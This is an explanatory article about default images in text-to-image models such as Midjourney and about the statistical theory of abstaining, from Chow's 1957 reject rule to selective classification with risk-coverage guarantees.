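# Can a text-to-image model abstain instead of returning a default image, and what would it cost?

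## What does an image generator do with a prompt it does not understand?

Text-to-image models such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT-Image, and Google's Imagen produce images from written prompts. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, and the trained models can draw a huge range of things, but not everything. When a prompt contains an invented name, a misspelt word or a word from a language that the training captions barely cover, the model still returns a picture. Sometimes that picture is a *default image*, a generic motif (such as a woman with a bird on her head) that the model also returns for many other unrelated prompts.

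A system that could *abstain* would return no image when it estimated that the image would probably not match the request. In a *policy refusal*, by contrast, a system returns no image because the request breaks a content rule, whether or not the model could depict it. Since C. K. Chow's work in 1957, statistics has had a theory of when a system should decline to answer. Image generators have mostly not used such a theory, partly because of how they work.

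### From prompt to picture

Before any drawing starts, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder splits the text into fragments of words and converts the fragments into vectors. It has no output for "word not found", so an invented word also becomes a string of fragments. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) argues that those fragments may carry associations from the real words in which they occur.

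The drawing starts as random noise, set by a number called the *seed*. A second network then removes the noise in a series of small steps. At each step, it uses the current canvas and the encoded prompt to predict which part of the canvas is noise, and the program subtracts some of that noise. The network learned to do this from real pictures to which its developers had added noise, using the captions as hints. The same prompt, seed and settings produce the same picture, while changing only the seed produces a different picture that should still show the same subject.

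Most of these systems also use *guidance*, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy canvas, c the encoded prompt, ∅ an empty prompt and s the guidance scale. At a scale of 1, the program would use the prompted prediction unchanged. At the scales of 5 to 11 that Fraser used in one set of tests, it goes well past that prediction, further from the unprompted one. For a familiar prompt, this sharpens the result. For an unfamiliar prompt, the bracketed difference contains whatever weak association the word fragments supplied, and guidance multiplies it. If that difference is close to zero, the picture drifts towards what the model would draw with no prompt. These last two effects are deduced from the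 formula, not from measurements of default images.

The model draws a sample from a probability distribution over images, p(image | prompt). The prompt changes how likely each image is, but every possible output is an image, so the model cannot return "no answer". A picture of a question mark would still be an image, and the model would produce one only if training had linked such pictures to the words in the prompt. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, call this a structural blind spot because developers train generators to produce an image every time, which leaves them with no mechanism for recognising gaps in their knowledge. Some newer generators build the picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, but they also sample from a distribution over images.

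However, the software around a commercial image model can return no image at all. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts to each of three commercial systems and retried blocked prompts up to five times. They got 8,808 images from DALL-E 3, 8,855 from GPT-Image-1.5 and all 8,960 from Imagen 4. They attribute the differences to the systems' safety guardrails, which makes the missing images policy refusals. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reports that short prompts sent directly to a local copy of the Ideogram model produced "refusal screens" in preliminary tests, so the evaluation used Ideogram only with its prompt rewriter. The reported trigger was the shortness of the prompts rather than unfamiliar words, but the result is still a reason not to say that image generators never decline.

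Many commercial systems also use a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands, translates or otherwise edits the prompt before the image model receives it. Users usually can't turn it off. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the user had written in. The rewriter may therefore remove or replace a word that the image model would not have understood.

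### Default images in Midjourney

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026), presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, introduced the term "default images" and was the first study of them. It defines them as visually similar images that result from dissimilar prompts. A model that draws much the same animal for "dog" and "labrador" is working correctly, because those prompts are similar. In one of the paper's examples of the failure, Midjourney returned a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face for *pagpag*, a Tagalog word for a dish made from leftover food scavenged from garbage dumps.

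For their manual study they wrote 130 prompts that a real user might plausibly type and that Midjourney would probably not recognise.

| Category | Prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | 20 | Shelan Creswell, Tzivani Rhekai |
| Corrupted words | 20 | Greagoft, Shuttastfr |
| Web addresses | 20 | the addresses of Facebook and Quora |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | 40 | *hevonen* (horse), *apoy* (fire) |
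| Glitch tokens (strings that make language models misbehave) | 10 | rawdownload |
| Syllables and abbreviations | 20 | bcd, rtyu |

The researchers chose these categories by trial and error. They dropped ambiguous words and e-mail addresses because these produced too few default images. They also dropped random character strings, emojis, misheard lyrics and abstract phrases such as "absolute ownership", which often produced default images, because they wanted prompts from people who were trying to get a meaningful picture. Since the 130 prompts are likely triggers, the rate at which they produce default images can't be used to estimate the rate for prompts in general.

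The researchers ran each prompt once in Midjourney 6.1, with square format, the settings for artistic flair and randomness at zero, and the same seed every time. Midjourney makes four images per prompt, so this produced 520 images. Two of the researchers then sorted the images together and agreed on ten recurring motifs, such as Lady-Birdhead, Floating-Head, Psychedelic-Eye and Fantasy-Castle. Six of the ten are women or faces, and most of the rest involve animals or plants. Different prompts could produce the same motif, and a single prompt could produce several. For example, the Tagalog words for child, dog and fire gave overlapping sets of default images. Because the two researchers sorted together, the study did not measure how far independent judges would agree, although the likeness is easy to see in the published examples.

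Five small follow-up tests show how fragile or sturdy the motifs are. The researchers judged all of them by eye.

With the same prompt and a new seed, Midjourney produced a different default image that shared only some of the motifs, and the authors concede that one might not connect the pictures. On their project page, Simonen and colleagues call default images stable across seeds, a stronger claim than the paper's own test supports. Every run in the main study used the same seed, so part of the likeness between its images may come from the shared starting noise. If so, comparing images against a gallery of ten known motifs would be a poor way to detect default images in ordinary use, where seeds are random.

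Adding style words to a prompt changed the look of the default image but not its motif. *Kinkku*, Finnish for ham, gave the same underlying picture in the style of cubism and as oil on canvas. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images for the same prompt, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones with related themes, such as floating objects and portraits entwined with plants or animals. Joining two trigger prompts still reliably gave default images, but joining all twenty prompts of a category into one string rarely gave any of the ten motifs.

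Another test put the trigger words inside longer prompts. Midjourney drew the parts it recognised, and the result no longer looked like a default image. Most Midjourney users tend to write long descriptive prompts, so they will seldom see a default image. Suppose someone asks for a candlelit kitchen table with a plate of *pagpag* on it. The model can draw the kitchen, the table and the candles, and put some other food on the plate. No motif recurs and nothing looks odd, yet the picture lacks the one thing the user cared about. An *unfamiliar prompt* (one whose key words the model has not learned to depict) therefore does not always produce a default image, and a system that checked only for default images would miss many unfamiliar prompts.

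### The search through 757,728 images

The manual study shows that researchers can find default images when they look for them. To find out whether these images also occur in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected 6,302,304 prompts from four public Midjourney channels on Discord. They left out non-square images, edited or enlarged images, and prompts that included a picture. Then they removed exact duplicates and every prompt longer than 25 characters. That left 189,432 prompts from July 2022 to March 2025, about 3% of those collected, with four images each, or 757,728 images in total.

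The search then follows the two halves of the definition, similar pictures first and dissimilar prompts second.

The researchers used CLIP to turn each image into a vector (an *embedding*). Images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge. A clustering program started with each image in its own group and kept merging the closest groups until the next merge would have joined groups more than 0.1 apart, a strict limit. The researchers dropped groups of fewer than three images. Some of the remaining groups still looked alike, so they then merged those whose centres had a similarity of at least 0.9. They processed each major Midjourney version separately because the table of all pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of images, and a single table for all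 versions would not have fitted in memory.

Most such clusters are innocent, since people who ask for dragons get dragons. So the next step counted words. For a cluster with M prompts, let freq(w) be the number of prompts that contain the word w. The overlap score is

L = max over w of freq(w) / M

and the researchers discarded the cluster if L was 0.5 or more, that is, if any one word appeared in at least half the prompts. This filter cannot tell that "labrador" and "dog" belong together. A second filter therefore turned the prompts themselves into embeddings, with a small language model, and discarded any cluster whose prompts had an average pairwise similarity above 0.3. The researchers settled on that figure after they had computed more than 100 clusterings with different settings and inspected the results.

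The 4,715 clusters that remained hold 36,243 images, just under 5% of the total. The median cluster has five images and the largest has 100. People do write prompts like those in the manual study, since the prompts behind these clusters also include fantasy names, domain names, typos, oxymorons and invented compounds.

The sample behind the "just under 5%" figure contains only short prompts, which are the most likely to trigger default images, so the researchers warn against generalising the figure to all Midjourney images. The figure also depends on the thresholds and the sample size. An image counts only if at least two near-twins are in the same collection, so more images would qualify in a larger collection. The clustering can wrongly count similar images that suit their prompts, since a misty landscape can suit two unrelated prompts, and it can miss a default motif when random seeds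 make the images vary too widely. The researchers therefore call them potential default images, and they have no hand-labelled sample from which to work out how many of the 36,243 are genuine.

None of the ten motifs from the manual study turned up in the large collection. The authors attribute this to random seeds, which fits their seed test. The model version may also be part of the reason, since only 51,712 of the 757,728 images come from version 6.1, the one used in the manual study, and more than half come from versions 1 to 4. The large study is better evidence that unrelated short prompts lead to recurring motifs than it is for any particular list of motifs.

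### Why it happens

Simonen and colleagues believe that gaps in the training data cause default images. They picture the model's internal space as a landscape in which known concepts are hills that attract the sampling process, while an unknown word leaves the process on the plain between them. This is an inference, because Midjourney is a closed system and its training data are not public. They could only check their prompts with a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned images from public datasets such as LAION, which developers commonly use for training. They acknowledge that Midjourney's sampling method or a hidden prompt rewriter could also contribute.

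Research on other models gives the explanation some support. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes a general drift towards common concepts to the rarity of unusual ones in training data. For example, models asked for "a shrimp made of steel" tend towards an ordinary shrimp. But in that case the model fails to combine familiar words, and the picture is still related to the prompt.

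The Finnish and Tagalog words point to a different kind of gap. Midjourney can draw a horse but apparently doesn't link the word *hevonen* to it. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about culture. It analysed two multilingual models that gave culturally neutral or English-biased pictures for prompts in other languages, and found that the models had the cultural knowledge but the prompts activated it too weakly. The text encoder can also react to the wrong property of a word. *SoS* (2026) tested seven models with prompts about 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. All but one strongly tended, in at least two languages, to follow the language of the prompt over its meaning, and the effect grew through the layers of the text encoder. Distinguishing a missing link from missing knowledge matters because a missing link has a simpler remedy than abstaining.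 A rewriter that translated *hevonen* would fix the prompt, but translation doesn't help if the model has never learned what the thing looks like.

Nonsense words offer a cleaner test, since no training picture can show what they mean. Fraser ran 354 strings, nearly all invented, through Stable Diffusion 1.5, made 16 images of each, and checked whether each image's nearest neighbour among all 5,664 came from the same string. This was true of one image in 16 for the median pronounceable random string and none for the median unpronounceable one. So an image of a meaningless string was typically closer to an image of some other string than to the rest of its own set. Default images would produce this result, but so would scattered images with no shared motif. Fraser also used the same 16 seeds for every string, so some neighbours may resemble each other because they started from the same noise.

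Some nonsense words did produce a motif of their own. All 16 images for "snudgeoid" were robot-like figures, "crashax" gave off-road vehicles, and "broomix" gave characters in the style of Franco-Belgian comics. Fraser credits sound symbolism, the tendency of clusters such as *sn-* or *cr-* to suggest certain meanings. Strings built from such clusters did score higher on average than random ones (0.37 against 0.21, where 1 means that every nearest neighbour came from the same string). *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. It tested whether CLIP links made-up words to round or jagged shapes, as people do. One version of CLIP could match real English adjectives to the shapes but performed at chance with made-up words. Familiar spelling is a simpler explanation for at least two of Fraser's three cases. Fraser disqualified "crashor" and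 "groomus" because they contain the English words "crash" and "groom", yet "crashax" contains "crash" and "broomix" contains "broom". If fragments of real words steer the picture, then unfamiliarity comes in degrees and is harder to measure, because even a quite unfamiliar word can produce consistent, specific images.

### Newer generators

The CHI study covers Midjourney only up to version 6.1. The researchers excluded version 7, released in April 2025, because it adapts images to the individual user. Midjourney released V8.1 on 30 April 2026 and later made it the default. According to Midjourney's *V8.1 is now the default model*, the new version adheres better to detailed prompts, but default images were not common with such prompts. Simonen and colleagues expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words, which is plausible but only a postulate.

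Image generators still lack the knowledge that some prompts require. Wang and colleagues analysed 20,840 prompts from a working image platform and built a benchmark of requests that demand knowledge of the world, such as the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo or the flag of Bhutan with the correct dragon. The leading open generators scored between 21 and 28 out of 100, at most half of what the best commercial systems reached. The range of such requests is very wide, since 93.1% of the 31,537 people, characters and things that the researchers extracted from user requests appeared in only one prompt. However, the failures they describe are confident fabrications, such as a polished picture of the wrong mascot, which need not resemble the wrong pictures for other prompts.

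*Going PLACES* (2026), in which local testers probed a text-to-image model for failures, reports some results that are closer to default images. Testers in Punjab who entered the names of local deities or asked for the cricketers Sachin Tendulkar and Virat Kohli got generic pictures of unrelated people. In Karnataka, the model depicted the harvest festival Onam as people mourning a death. Nobody checked whether the same generic people recur across unrelated prompts, so these recognition failures may or may not be default images.

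The best models have improved at depicting abstract words. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested six current generators on 150 abstract Chinese words, one at a time, with three images per word from each generator. An AI judge passed 90.4% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 as adequate expressions of the word, but only 12.7% of those from Qwen-Image and 10.2% of those from NextStep-1.1. The judge's scores correlated only modestly with those of human raters (0.36), so the large gaps are more reliable than the exact percentages. GPT-Image-2 was also the most repetitive of the six, often drawing wedding rings and hearts for *marriage* and a bird in flight for *freedom*. These motifs fit their words and recur within a single concept, unlike a default image, which recurs across concepts and fits none of them. A study in the journal *Patterns*, which Schonauer (2026) reported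 for the trade press in *AI Image Generators Default to the Same 12 Photo Styles, Study Finds*, also found repetition that was not a response to an unfamiliar word. In that study, AI models that fed each other's output back and forth settled on a handful of visual motifs.

The newest Midjourney, V8.1, could be checked directly. The 130 prompts are public, and at about four seconds per standard image, a single pass would take under ten minutes. Sorting the images would take longer, and it would require several seeds per prompt to distinguish motifs that come from the model from likenesses that come from the noise.

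## What is the reject option, and when does Chow's rule decline?

An image model cannot return "no answer", so a rule outside the model has to decide when to withhold a picture. The theory of such rules began with machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, which states and proves a rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name one. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, which Chow wrote at IBM and published in 1970, restates the rule and adds a general relation between errors and declined inputs. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (IEEE Press, 1977) reprints both papers.

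The machines read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. Each character passed a magnet and then a read head, which turned it into an electrical signal. The machine compared samples of that signal with the ideal signal for each character it could recognize. The right character would always match best if the printing were perfect and there were no electrical noise, but poor printing and noisy circuits could make two characters match about equally well. One possible safeguard was a rule of thumb under which the machine declined to identify the character whenever the second-best match came within a preset fraction of the best.

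Chow instead looked for the best possible rule, which required assigning a penalty to every outcome. An undetected misreading has the largest penalty and a correct reading the smallest. Declining falls in between because someone then has to rescan the document or inspect it by hand. A *reject option* is this extra action, "no answer", with its own penalty.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose there are n classes (ten, for a machine that reads digits) and exactly one is right for each input x. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that class i is the right one, given the machine's measurements. Chow's machine would calculate this from how often each character occurs and how likely that character is to produce the observed signal. Let m(x) be the largest of the pᵢ(x).

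Now set the cost of a correct answer at 0, the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of declining at d. If the system answers with class k, it is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ(x), so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − m(x). Declining costs d whatever the truth is. So the system should decline when

1 − m(x) > d, or equivalently m(x) < 1 − d

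and answer with the most probable class otherwise. If the two sides are equal, either action is as good as the other.

No rule has a lower expected loss than Chow's rule. On each input x, a rule can only answer with some class, decline, or choose between these actions at random, and none of these has an expected loss below the smaller of 1 − m(x) and d. Chow's rule achieves that minimum on every input, so it also minimizes the average over inputs, which is the overall expected loss.

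Real costs rarely come as 0, 1 and d, but they convert easily. If a correct answer costs W_c, an error W_e and declining W_r, then

d = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

For example, suppose a correct reading costs nothing, a hand inspection costs 5 cents, and a misread cheque costs a dollar on average. Then d is 0.05, and the machine should decline whenever its top probability is below 0.95.

With d = 0.3, the system answers only if its top probability is at least 0.7. Here is what that means for three inputs:

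| Top probability | Expected cost of answering | Expected cost of declining | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Decline |

Chow's rule gives a total expected loss of 0.68, compared with 0.83 for answering all three inputs and 0.90 for declining all three. The system declines the last input even though its best answer is more likely right than wrong, and it would do so whether the remaining 0.45 belonged to a single rival or was spread over nine. The rule of thumb about the second-best match, applied to these probabilities, could treat those two cases differently, which would be a mistake when all errors carry the same loss.

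Chow's rule never declines if the cost of declining, d, is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of classes. The n probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/n, and the expected cost of answering is at most 1 − 1/n. This limit is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand, so when there are many possible answers, declining can be worthwhile even if it costs almost as much as an error.

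Researchers now apply the same rule to language models. Some evaluations give the model a confidence threshold t and award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the points lost relative to a correct answer are Chow's penalties rescaled, with a penalty for declining of d = 1 − t. A wrong answer scores −3 at t = 0.75, where d is 0.25, and −9 at t = 0.9, where d is 0.1. If a model's estimates of its chance of being correct are accurate, following Chow's rule gives it the best expected score.

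### What each declined input buys

A designer who can't quantify the harm of errors can still ask how many errors the system would avoid by declining a given share of inputs. Let R be the share of all inputs the system declines and E the share of all inputs it answers wrongly. As d falls from its upper limit towards zero, R rises and E falls, and the points (R, E) trace the *error-reject curve*.

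Chow proved in 1957 that no rule gets below this curve. If another rule declines the same share of inputs but not the same ones, then for every input it answers that Chow's rule declines, it must decline one that Chow's rule answers. The extra inputs it answers have an error probability of at least d, and the ones it declines in exchange have an error probability of at most d, so the exchange cannot reduce the number of errors.

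The 1970 paper adds the slope of the curve. Lower the cost of declining slightly, from d to d − Δ. The inputs that the system newly declines are those whose error probability lies between d − Δ and d. If they make up a share ΔR of all inputs, then the errors removed come to between (d − Δ)·ΔR and d·ΔR. As Δ shrinks, the two bounds meet, and

dE/dR = −d

On the left, the d's are the usual signs for a derivative. At d = 0.3, declining another thousand borderline inputs removes about 300 errors but also discards about 700 correct answers. If the system scores each input by its error probability, 1 − m(x), it declines when the score exceeds the threshold d, so the slope of the curve is minus the threshold.

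The slope flattens as the system declines more, since the worst inputs go first. Chow worked through a case with two equally common classes whose signals follow bell curves of the same width. With the centres two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give these figures, as percentages of all inputs:

| Cost of declining, d | Declined | Declined, though the answer would have been right | Answered wrongly |
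|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 15.9 |
| 0.3 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 52.1 | 38.1 | 1.8 |

Declining the first 20.5 inputs in every hundred removes about eight errors. Lowering d from 0.2 to 0.1 declines almost as many inputs again but removes fewer than three more errors. In the last row of the table, the system declines over half of its inputs, and it would have answered nearly three-quarters of those correctly. These figures assume that the system knows the probabilities exactly. A real system with a cruder score has to decline more inputs that it would have answered correctly to get the same reduction in errors.

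The curve of error rate against rejection rate sometimes has gaps. In another of Chow's examples, the two classes have flat distributions that overlap in one region, where every signal has an error probability of one third. The system either declines the whole region, which is 3/8 of all inputs, and makes no errors, or answers all of it and gets 1/8 of all inputs wrong. It can only reach a point in between by choosing at random which signals in the region to answer.

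The slope also allows a designer to estimate errors without checking any answers. Each thin slice of declined inputs would have contained errors at the rate of its threshold, so adding up the slices that the system still answers gives E. Chow considered this practical because finding a misreading takes a human inspector, whereas the machine can count its own declined inputs. But the estimate relies on accurate probabilities. An overconfident system will calculate too few errors, and its count of declined inputs won't reveal the mistake. Chow suggested checking the assumed probabilities by measuring the error-reject curve on labelled data and comparing it with the curve they predict.

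### Errors of different sizes

Chow noted in 1957 that misreading a four as an asterisk may matter less than misreading it as a nine, because an asterisk in the middle of a sum of money is easy to notice. So the original rule allows a separate penalty for every combination of true character and answer. The machine calculates the expected penalty for each possible answer and for declining, then chooses the option with the smallest.

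Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general form. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from giving answer a when the truth is y. For an input x, the lowest expected loss of any answer is

r(x) = min over a of Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, a)

where the sum runs over all possible truths y. The system declines when r(x) is greater than the cost of declining. With a loss of 0 for right and 1 for wrong, r(x) is just 1 − m(x), and this becomes the simple rule again.

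When some errors have larger losses than others, the top probability alone no longer determines whether the machine should decline. Suppose that declining has a loss d of 0.3, confusing a four with a nine has a loss of 1, and confusing a four with an asterisk has a loss of 0.2. If a character has a 0.55 probability of being a four and a 0.45 probability of being a nine, answering "four" has an expected loss of 0.45, so the machine declines. If the alternative is an asterisk instead of a nine, with the same probabilities, the expected loss is only 0.09, so the machine should answer.

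The cost of declining can also vary from input to input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), and the system then declines when the top probability is no higher than 1 − c(x). This would suit a service where some users can easily try again and others can't.

All of this assumes that someone can state the cost of declining in the same units as the cost of an error, which is hard if one is staff time and the other is, say, a user's dissatisfaction. Franc and colleagues therefore also examined two formulations that don't require a cost of declining. These use *coverage*, the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk*, the average loss among those inputs. A designer can ask for the greatest coverage that keeps selective risk below a target, or for the lowest selective risk that keeps coverage above a target. They proved that a rule of the same form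 is optimal in both cases. It answers inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, declines those above it and, if necessary, randomises among those exactly on it. This also holds for a fixed classifier that isn't optimal, provided that r(x) is the expected loss of the answers that classifier gives.

The choice between setting a penalty and setting a target error rate matters less than it seems, because both lead to a threshold on expected loss. But not every target is sensible. In the table above, a target of 2% errors means declining about half of all inputs, which only makes sense if an error is roughly ten times as bad as declining.

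### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's proof assumes the probabilities are known. In practice, a system estimates them from data, and the harm from an estimation error depends on the kind of error.

Small errors in the estimated probability usually do little harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. If declining costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the rule answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, and close to the threshold answering and declining cost nearly the same. If the input in the earlier example with an estimated 0.72 really had a top probability of 0.69, answering it would cost 0.31 and declining would cost 0.30.

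Moving the threshold can also correct for consistent overconfidence. If a system reports 0.95 whenever the true probability is 0.8, and 0.8 whenever it is 0.6, its scores are too high but still in the right order, so a higher threshold can correct the decisions. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a confidence score often only needs to rank cases accurately. The designer still needs examples with known answers to set the threshold.

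Changing the threshold can't fix confidence scores that rank inputs in the wrong order. Take d = 0.3 again and two kinds of input. For kind A, the system's confidence is 0.8 but it is right only 60% of the time. For kind B, its confidence is 0.65 and it is right 80% of the time. It should decline A and answer B, but any single threshold low enough to accept B also accepts A. If the two kinds are equally common, the best single threshold gives an average loss of 0.30 per input, compared with 0.25 for the right decisions.

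Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, describe this problem with two overlapping classes, where the system overestimates the probability of one class in the overlap and underestimates that of the other. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. If the system assigns inputs A and B in the example above to different classes, a threshold of 0.85 for A's class and 0.6 for B's class would give the right decisions. At any given rate of declining, the best set of separate thresholds can't do worse than a common one, because the separate thresholds can all be set equal.

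They tested this on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near the English village of Feltwell, which two classifiers labeled as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. Separate thresholds for each class gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold when the classifiers declined up to 20% of the pixels. However, the researchers chose the thresholds using the same test pixels on which they reported accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the peculiarities of a test set better than one can, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new images. The theoretical point does not depend on the experiment. Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, also found Chow's rule inappropriate for two-class problems when the probability estimates were unreliable.

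How much abstaining helps a system that learns from examples also depends on what it is learning. Jiang analysed this for problems with two labels and no noise, comparing the best learner that may abstain with the best one that may not, each in its worst case. When the cost of declining is 0.1, abstaining can reduce the expected cost at most fivefold. If the learner is looking for a single cut-off on a line, the reduction keeps growing as the cost of errors rises. A learner looking for an interval gets only a limited reduction once it has many examples, however high the cost of errors. A very short interval could lie between any two examples, so a learner that abstained wherever it couldn't rule one out might have to abstain almost everywhere.

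Chow's rule also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. If a classifier trained only on digits is given the letter Q, its ten probabilities still add up to 1, and nearly all of that may fall on zero. The rule would then answer "zero" instead of declining. It performs what Hendrickx and colleagues call *ambiguity rejection*, which means declining when the known classes are hard to tell apart. It does not perform *novelty rejection*, which means declining because the input is unlike anything in the training data.

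## How do later methods trade errors against answers given?

Most work after Chow still considered only inputs that belong to one of the known classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, noted that most reject mechanisms up to then relied on ambiguity or low confidence. But many of the resulting methods accept any score that ranks inputs by how likely the system is to get them wrong. They could therefore also use an *unfamiliarity score*, which is higher when the model is less likely to know what the user asked for. Someone still has to find a good score, and future inputs have to resemble those the designer used to set the threshold.

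### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a system that can decline as a pair of functions. The function f gives the answer, and g is 1 for inputs that the system answers and 0 for inputs that it declines. Coverage φ and selective risk R are then

φ = avg[ g(X) ]

R = avg[ ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X) ] / φ

Here Y is the right answer, ℓ is the loss (1 for an error and 0 otherwise) and the averages are over all inputs. Chow's error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of all inputs, whereas selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs answered. If a system declines 20 of 100 inputs and gets 8 of the other 80 wrong, Chow's error rate is 8% and the selective risk is 10%.

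Suppose a classifier has labelled ten images. The table lists them from the most confident answer to the least. Each row shows what happens if the classifier answers for that image and all those above it, and declines the rest.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
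| 0.91 | right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.82 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The last column shows the curve for a perfect score, which would rank all seven right answers above the three wrong ones. The real score ranks one mistake fifth, so a system allowed no errors can answer only the top four images, although the classifier labels seven correctly.

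El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Suppose the labels contain no noise and the true rule is on a finite list of candidates. The system can keep every candidate that fits its training examples and answer only where all of them agree. It never errs, because the true rule is among those it kept. The guaranteed upper limit on the share of inputs it declines shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. This limit doesn't extend to every infinite set of candidates. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or a plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must decline every input.

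### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

In the table, a threshold of 0.9 gives no errors, but four right answers are weak evidence about the next thousand. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Their method starts with a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate and a *calibration set* (labelled examples that the designer keeps aside for choosing the threshold). It sorts the examples by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. At each one it counts the n examples that the system would answer and the k errors among them, then solves this equation for b:

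Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. The solution b is the highest error rate that is still plausible, where δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold so that the system answers more often, and if b is above the target, it tries a higher one.

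With no errors, the equation reduces to b = 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 0.001, four right answers out of four show only that the true error rate is below 82%. Getting the bound below 2% takes 342 answers with no errors. The full method needs somewhat more answers, because it divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and all later inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. The bound is valid for any score, but with a poor score the system answers fewer inputs or the bound stays above the target.

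Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the ResNet-50 network. They used the network's highest class probability as the score. They set thresholds on about 25,000 images and checked them on about 25,000 others, with δ = 0.001.

| Target error rate | Share of test images answered | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
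| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% |

The system had to decline nearly three-quarters of the images to cut its error rate from 25% to under 2%, and it would have labelled nearly two-thirds of the declined images correctly. When an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses, the system could answer 59% of the images at a 2% error target. Across all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target in the paper, the error rate on the test images never exceeded the bound. These coverage figures are out of date because ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and later classifiers make fewer errors, but the method doesn't depend on the network.

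### Training a network to decline

Instead of adding a threshold to a classifier that is already trained, one can train the classifier and the decision to decline together. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, credit this approach to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016). Geifman and El-Yaniv argue for it with the example of an exam that has ten questions on ten topics, where each student answers only five. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who spreads the same effort over all ten.

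SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs: a predicted class, a selection value between 0 and 1, and a second prediction that serves only during training. Training minimises

α · [ R + λ · max(0, c − φ)² ] + (1 − α) · L_aux

where R is the selective risk on the training images, φ the coverage, c the coverage that the designer wants, and λ the weight of the penalty for answering too little. L_aux is the ordinary loss of the second prediction over all the images. Without this last term, the network would concentrate on an easy fraction of the images before it had learned useful visual features, and could settle on the wrong fraction.

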